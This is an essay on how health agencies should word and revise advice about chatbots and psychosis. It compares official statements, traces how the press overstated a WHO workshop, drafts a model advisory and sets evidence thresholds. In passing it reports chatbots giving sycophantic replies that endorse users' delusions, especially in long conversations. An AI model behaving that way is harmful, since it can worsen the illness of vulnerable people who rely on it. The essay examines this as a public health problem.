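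Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan tested whether people follow advice that has changed. They told 596 Americans that officials did not recommend sanitising mobile phones daily, and told half of them that the study behind this advice had tested only landlines. Everyone then read that new tests showed a benefit and that officials now recommended daily sanitising. Among people not already inclined to clean their phones, 67% of those told about the weakness said they would probably follow the new advice, compared with 55% of those not told. Among people already inclined to do so, the figures were 82% and 93%, though chance could explain that drop. People not already inclined made up about three quarters of the sample, so disclosing the weakness raised acceptance by roughly 6 points overall.

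It also made people less willing to accept the original advice, with odds 37% lower. That is understandable, since the study was of the wrong kind of phone, and a less obvious weakness might have put fewer people off. Heavy chatbot users resemble the reluctant group, since they would not otherwise cut back. An honest first advisory may therefore persuade fewer of them at first but leave more willing to listen later. Charlotte Dries, who led the experiment on a vaccine and heart inflammation, cautioned in the Undark interview that the participants were mostly young and educated and that the set-up was very artificial. The same limits apply to most of this research.

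### A checklist for the day of release

An agency will find it easier to revise its advice if it decides how it will do so before it knows what later evidence will show. It should have the following ready when it publishes the advice.

1. **A review date.** Print it beside the advice, with the job title of the official responsible. The advice should lapse on that date unless the agency renews it, so that an old warning cannot survive through neglect.
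2. **Triggers for tightening.** *From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends stating what evidence would prompt a revision and what people should then do differently. For example: "If a trial shows that patients who cut down relapse less often, we will advise all clinics to offer this help."
3. **Triggers for withdrawal.** These should be as specific as the triggers for tightening. An agency might end its advice to patients if a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit finds none. It might exempt a model that rarely endorses delusions in independent tests, and restore the advice if an update makes that model worse.
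4. **A forewarning in plain words.** de Beaumont Foundation's *Communicating about uncertainty* suggests wording such as "When we learn new things, we modify our recommendations to best protect your health." The agency should add the review date, which turns a general reassurance into a commitment that people can check.
5. **A public log of changes.** Keep every version online. *Vaccine communication* advises explaining what has changed, what has not, and the evidence for the revision. Each entry should also state whether the evidence changed or the agency merely corrected its wording, because critics will otherwise treat an edited sentence as a retreat.
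6. **A list of people to notify.** Record which clinics, schools, companies and patient groups received the advice, and send them the revision before the press has it. A clinic that has asked patients to give up a chatbot they relied on needs to know promptly if the reason has gone. The agency should also announce a withdrawal as prominently as it announced the warning, with a headline, a spokesperson and a short version for journalists, and survey the public a few months later to find out whether people still believe the old advice.

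## The statements made so far on chatbots and delusions, and a model statement

By December 2026, several bodies had published statements relevant to chatbots and delusions, most of them before the Vanderbilt hospital study appeared. None of the statements compared here includes an official finding that chatbots cause psychosis. The strongest claims came from headline writers, campaigners and politicians, who sometimes attributed them to a health authority.

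### What the bodies wrote

The most detailed statement is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025). The APA wrote that chatbots had already had unsafe interactions with vulnerable people, including encouraging "delusional thinking or beliefs, or even 'AI psychosis'". Many such replies were later found in the Stanford logs, which supports the APA's claim about what chatbots write. But psychosis is an illness, and the sentence doesn't make clear whether the APA thought chatbots had started it, worsened it or only agreed with people who already had it. In a clearer passage later on, the APA warned that a sycophantic chatbot could amplify a user's unhealthy thoughts, "potentially locking them into a cycle that exacerbates their mental illness".

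The APA was more open about its doubts over the benefits of chatbots than over their harms. When discussing whether general-purpose chatbots help with mental health, it noted that the research relied on methods that "do not allow for strong conclusions". Its sentence on delusions has one reference and no such caveat.

Most of its advice is easy to follow. It advises clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use, and relatives to watch for changes in sleep, withdrawal from other people and mentions of an AI friend. The APA also asked developers to tell users prominently that they are talking to an AI. A banner of that kind had no detectable effect in the later experiment with GPT-4o.

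The American Psychological Association has since used stronger wording. The summary line of its September 2026 magazine article refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", and "induced" means caused.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent developers a letter. It is a legal demand, so it does not belong on the ladder of health statements. Its phrase "sycophantic and delusional outputs" is well chosen, though, because "delusional" describes the chatbot's text and does not imply that anyone is ill.

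The National Academy of Medicine, a non-profit that advises Americans on health policy, held a public discussion in January 2026. Its summary, *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, states that chatbots "may have caused" AI psychosis "in a small number of cases". One of its headings reads "Chatbots are Likely Harming People, But We Can't Measure How Much". The psychiatrist John Torous explained that researchers had neither an agreed list of harms nor methods for measuring them, so "likely" rested on the panellists' judgement. Ragy Girgis, who studies psychosis at Columbia University, went well beyond the evidence by suggesting that anyone who enters unusual or depressive material into a chatbot is at risk of the idea getting worse. The academy closed with a disclaimer that the views were those of individuals, not a group consensus.

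Two bodies that serve the US Congress were more restrained. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in August that much of what we know about these interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggested that Congress could fund long-term studies. According to Legis1's summary, the report says prolonged use "may contribute to" dependence, isolation and other harms. The GAO wrote in November that some developers had added safeguards after chatbots "were linked to individuals harming themselves", a phrase that many readers take as causal. It also explained that sycophancy is hard to remove because users have to change their own settings, and companies have to adjust their instructions to the model and the rewards they train it with.

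Members of Congress have been less careful than their researchers. IAPP's *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues* quotes Representative Yvette Clarke defining "AI psychosis" as what happens when talking to a chatbot "leads to distorted beliefs or even delusions". That definition assumes the chatbot caused the delusions, so it excludes anyone whose delusions came first.

WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) became the best known of these statements, although it does not mention delusions or psychosis.

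| Body and date | Kind of statement | Claim about cause | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, November 2025 | Advisory | Chatbots have encouraged delusional thinking and could worsen mental illness | Clinicians to ask about use, families to watch for changes, developers to add safeguards |
| State attorneys general, December 2025 | Legal demand | Chatbots produce "delusional outputs" | Safeguards from developers |
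| National Academy of Medicine, January 2026 | Summary of a panel discussion | Chatbots "may have caused" a few cases | Limits on conversation length, links to crisis services |
| WHO, March 2026 | News item about a workshop | None about delusions | Monitoring, and tools designed with clinicians and patients |
| Greene-Sanders, August 2026 | Briefing for legislators | Prolonged use "may contribute to" harm | Possible funding for long-term studies |
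| GAO, November 2026 | Briefing for legislators | Chatbots "linked to" self-harm | Nothing from the public |

The WHO and the National Academy of Medicine gave no date for reviewing what they had published. The APA's recommendations, based on "the scientific evidence to date", came eleven months before the Vanderbilt study.

### How a workshop's proposal became a WHO position

On January 29, 2026, more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and policy met for an online workshop. The digital ethics centre at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands organised it with WHO's support. The centre is a WHO Collaborating Centre, an outside institution that WHO designates to help with its work. On March 20 WHO described the results in a "departmental update", a news item on its website. The first recommendation was that generative AI use "should be recognized as a public mental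 health concern" and that governments, health systems and industry should respond accordingly.

The participants proposed that others recognise a concern. Nothing in the update indicates that WHO had accepted the proposal. WHO's formal guidelines go through systematic reviews and an internal review committee, and one online workshop is a much lighter process.

Press reports differed on who made the recommendation. EMJ's *Experts Flag AI as Public Mental Health Concern* credited the right people in its headline. DevelopmentAid's *WHO experts warn* described the participants as WHO's own experts, though most worked elsewhere. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) credited WHO in its headline, then explained in the first sentence that the recommendations came from a workshop. The headline of AI in Arabia's *WHO Says AI Is Now a Public Mental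 Health Concern* (2026) presented a proposal from a group of specialists as a fact that WHO had announced.

Later coverage introduced more changes. AI in Arabia described three recommendations in its text but listed four in a table. The extra one, on systems for referring people in crisis, came from a single participant's remark that consensus on the subject was urgently needed. The article also claimed that the Collaborating Centre arrangement gives such recommendations "formal weight with member states", which the update does not say. DevelopmentAid altered a quotation from Alain Labrique, WHO's director of digital health. He had said that "we as WHO and its stakeholders must ensure" that these systems are safe. DevelopmentAid's version, still in quotation marks, said that the systems "must be designed and governed" safely, which removed WHO's acceptance of some responsibility.

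WHO made these mistakes easy to make. It published the proposals on its website under the heading "Key recommendations", alongside remarks from three of its officials, and did not say whether it had adopted them. A hurried journalist could reasonably assume that it had. If it had not, one sentence at the top could have prevented most of the confusion: "These are the participants' recommendations, and WHO has not adopted them." The National Academy of Medicine published such a sentence, but at the end, where few readers would see it.

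An agency drafting its own statement on delusions should not cite the WHO update in support. The update presents no evidence on delusions, and citing it as a WHO position would repeat the newspapers' mistake with more authority behind it.

### "We are in a public health emergency"

The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on October 19 and 20, 2026, at the University of North Carolina. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and that the guests also included campaigners, lawyers, funders and bereaved parents. It quotes Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as saying, "We are in a public health emergency."

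"Public health emergency" has a legal meaning. In the United States the health secretary can declare one, which releases funds and relaxes some rules, and WHO can declare an international one. The Future of Life Institute can do neither, so Hashad was expressing an opinion about how serious the problem is, and it may be a defensible one. An emergency can justify acting before the research is finished, but somebody has to show that the harm is large, and nobody has yet separated any harm chatbots cause from the many cases of delusion that would have occurred anyway.

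The conference participants agreed on something more modest. They named seven areas that urgently need research, including mental illness, dependency and child development, and planned a literature review that they would keep updating. SmarterArticles credited the "emergency" quotation to Hashad but introduced it as "the language they used", right after listing researchers from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. It then defended the "emergency framing" by citing the WHO workshop as a signal from an institution "not known for alarmism". The WHO update does not use the word "emergency". A reader could easily conclude that a conference of scientists had declared an emergency and that WHO agreed.

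Other accounts of the conference were calmer. The headline of Chatterjee's (2026) report for the American broadcaster NPR, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, leaves open what the impact is. The title of the coalition's own press release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026), goes on to promise action on "AI's Psychological Harms". When Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced the coalition's launch in February, it was called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition later dropped "Harms", which suits a body that is still investigating. It openly describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

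Campaigners can bring researchers money and access to families, so this mixture isn't improper. But an agency should treat the coalition's leaders as witnesses and not let them decide what the evidence supports. One of them, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, said in Senate testimony that it was "critical to sound an alarm" about chatbots in toys for infants and toddlers (Prinstein, 2025). Prinstein disclosed in a footnote that some of the papers cited were preprints or preliminary data, but senators who were listening could not hear that caveat.

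Journalists strengthen claims about research in the same way. The headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) ends with the claim that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms", but the summary beneath it says only that, according to a paper, extensive use "can be linked to" severe outcomes.

### A model statement

Current evidence supports an advisory for people who have already been ill and a signal notice for everyone else. A statement of just over 200 words can include both.

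> **Chatbots and psychosis: advice for people who have been ill, and a notice that we are investigating**
>
> Long chatbot conversations probably make some people's psychosis worse, but nobody knows whether they can start one. Doctors at one American medical centre described 28 patients whose psychosis got worse while they were using a chatbot, though some may have used it more because they were already becoming ill. Nobody has compared heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little, so we don't know how often this happens. We judge it more likely than not (above 50%) that a chatbot that agrees with everything can worsen an existing psychosis, but nobody has measured this. If you have had psychosis or mania, we advise you to avoid long sessions, especially at night, to tell your care team how you use chatbots, and to keep taking prescribed medication. If a relative stops sleeping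 or confides only in a chatbot, we advise contacting a doctor early. We are not advising anyone else to use chatbots less, but we suggest talking to someone you trust before acting on an important belief you formed with one. We are asking chatbot companies for records that could show whether chatbots start psychosis. We will change this advice if the evidence changes, and it will lapse on June 1, 2027, unless we renew it. Our website lists the findings that would make us strengthen or withdraw it.

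The model statement's title names both an advisory and a notice because the threshold rule gives a different answer for each claim. With the earlier illustrative figures, a 60% chance that chatbots worsen psychosis is well above the 31% needed for an advisory, while a 15% chance that they start it justifies only a notice. The sentence under the title summarizes both claims together for journalists, so that a headline writer would have to leave one out deliberately.

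The count of 28 comes from the stocktaking, and the next sentence gives the rival explanation so that readers see it before they settle on a cause. The statement omits the 0.013% rate from Vanderbilt because it doesn't measure a user's risk, and the Human Line Project's tally because it overlaps with the press cases and the research logs. It includes "Nobody has compared heavy users" so that readers know which study is missing.

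The phrase "we think" does not require a survey of experts, and "more likely than not" is accompanied by a figure. That figure should come from a vote of an independent panel. If most members put the probability below 31%, the agency should publish the notice without the advice to patients. Suitable bodies may soon exist. PATH's *Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission* announces a new global commission to examine what these tools do, for whom and at what risk.

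People would lose little by following any of this advice if the suspicion proved false. "Avoid long sessions" has no limit in hours because no study has found a safe one, and readers would mistake an invented limit for a finding. Researchers do know that models tend to behave worse as conversations grow longer. The line about medication is there because the patient in the first published case had stopped taking an antipsychotic before relapsing, and because much of the damage from earlier scares came from what people gave up. The statement includes "We are not advising anyone else to use chatbots less" because an estimated 38,000 or so heavy users would have to cut back for a year to prevent one first episode. Without that sentence, many healthy people would assume that the advice applied to them.

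The request for company records is the first step in collecting evidence that could end the inquiry. The next sentence warns that the advice may change and gives the date it expires.

The statement leaves out clinicians because they should get their own letter a few days earlier, so that they don't first hear the news from worried patients, as British doctors did in 1995. The letter would ask them to question every patient with psychosis about chatbot use. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports that researchers recommended routine questions after every version of ChatGPT they tested gave some inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by then, but the questions are useful whichever model a patient uses.

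### Findings that would strengthen or withdraw it

The website the statement mentions should list possible results in advance, with the decision each would lead to. An agency can work out these decisions by updating its odds. A 60% probability that the harm is real is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding a difference if the harm is real, and a 10% chance if it is not, allowing for patients and doctors knowing who is getting help to cut down on chatbot use. A positive result is then 8 times as likely if the harm is real, so it would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%, above the 80% needed for a causal declaration.

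If about 28% of patients relapse within a year, and cutting down lowers that to 20%, the trial would need about 440 heavy users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A negative result would be 4.5 times as likely if the harm is not real as if it is, and would lower the probability that the harm is real from 60% to 25%. That would still justify the notice but not the advice to patients. To bring the probability below the notice's threshold of 4.8%, the trial would need a 98% chance of detecting the harm, which would take about 900 patients in each group.

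Testing the claim that chatbots start psychosis requires a different study, one that compares new cases in heavy and light users. People who are already vulnerable may be drawn to heavy use, so such a study could find a doubled risk even if chatbots were harmless. If the chance of that were one in four, finding a doubled risk would raise the probability that the claim is true from 15% to only 36%.

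| Finding | New probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with 440 patients per group: those who cut down relapse less | Worsening: 60% to 92% | Declare that heavy use can worsen psychosis |
| Same trial: no difference | Worsening: 60% to 25% | Withdraw the advice to patients and keep the notice |
| Trial with 900 patients per group: no difference | Worsening: 60% to 3% | Close that part of the inquiry |
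| 90,000 heavy and 90,000 light users followed for a year: risk doubled | Starting: 15% to 36% | Issue an advisory for all heavy users |
| Same study: no difference | Starting: 15% to just under 5% | Close the inquiry into a doubling of risk |

The starting probabilities and thresholds are illustrations, and a panel's own figures would change some of these decisions. A negative result rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect. A fall in relapses from 28% to 25.5% would matter to patients, but a trial would need about 4,900 people in each group to detect it. So when the agency withdraws its advice, it should state how large an effect the trial could have missed. It should also check that patients in the trial used chatbots less, because otherwise a negative result would show only that the help did not reduce their use.

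These studies would take a year or more, but some evidence could arrive sooner. The agency should bring its panel back at once, rather than wait for June, if OpenAI compares the same users before and after its sycophantic update of April 2025 and finds that signs of delusion rose and fell with the model's behaviour. It should do the same if hospitals that start asking every patient about chatbots find many previously healthy people who fell ill after months of heavy use.

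### Those who want a firmer warning

Some psychiatrists think a statement full of doubts is too timid. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that forced validation makes chatbots "tragically incompetent at providing reality testing" for the people who need it most, and that companies left mental health professionals out of the chatbots' training. If that is right, the mechanism of harm is clear enough, and such a statement gives companies a reason to delay.

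The hardest problem for the model statement is that some people who need its advice may not be able to follow it. The advice is for people who "have had psychosis or mania", but 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode. Someone in a first episode has no diagnosis yet and, because of the illness, may not think anything is wrong. Clinics could reach some of these people, because 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before. Relatives could reach others, but the rest would probably miss the advice.

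A firmer warning would not reach most of them either, and changing the product would protect them better. An agency that accepts this objection should therefore leave its claim about cause as it is and also demand that companies, for example, publish how often each model endorses delusions in independent tests. Asking companies to test their models is reasonable even when the probability that chatbots cause psychosis is far too low to justify declaring that they do.

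Of the chatbot bills that American state legislators introduced in 2026, 16 had become law by August without a causal declaration, which suggests that a declaration would add fairly little to what an advisory achieves. A campaigner who believes that companies and legislators will act only after a declaration might put the extra benefit higher. In the earlier table, a declaration does one and a half times as much good as an advisory. If it did three times as much, the threshold for making it would fall from 80% to 50%, and a 60% probability would be enough.

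### Those who want no warning

Others would say nothing to the public until somebody has run a proper comparison. They can point out that coincidence could produce every published case, and that the 50% figure is a guess. A warning would also prompt doctors to report more cases, which the press would take as confirmation. According to the GAO, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Frightening them could do real damage, since some may have nobody else to ask.

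The coverage of the WHO workshop strengthens this case because it shows that an authority doesn't control what the public hears. WHO published a mild proposal about monitoring and design, and within weeks a headline presented it as an official finding. An agency that writes "probably make some people's psychosis worse" should expect a headline like "Chatbots cause psychosis, officials say", and its careful wording won't help people who see only the headline.

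But even without a statement from an agency, people are already reading that chatbots appear to cause serious harm and that there is a public health emergency. An agency that tells healthy users it is not asking them to cut back may calm more people than it alarms. In the threshold rule, that would lower C, the cost of a false alarm, and the statement would help some readers even if chatbots proved harmless.

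The agency can find out whether the statement calms or alarms people by adding a comparison group to its online test of the wording. One group would see the statement with a headline that a careless newspaper might write, and the other would see only existing coverage. If the first group is more likely to believe that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, the opponents of a public warning are right about this wording. The agency should then rewrite the statement and, if a new version does no better, send the advice only to clinicians and patient groups.
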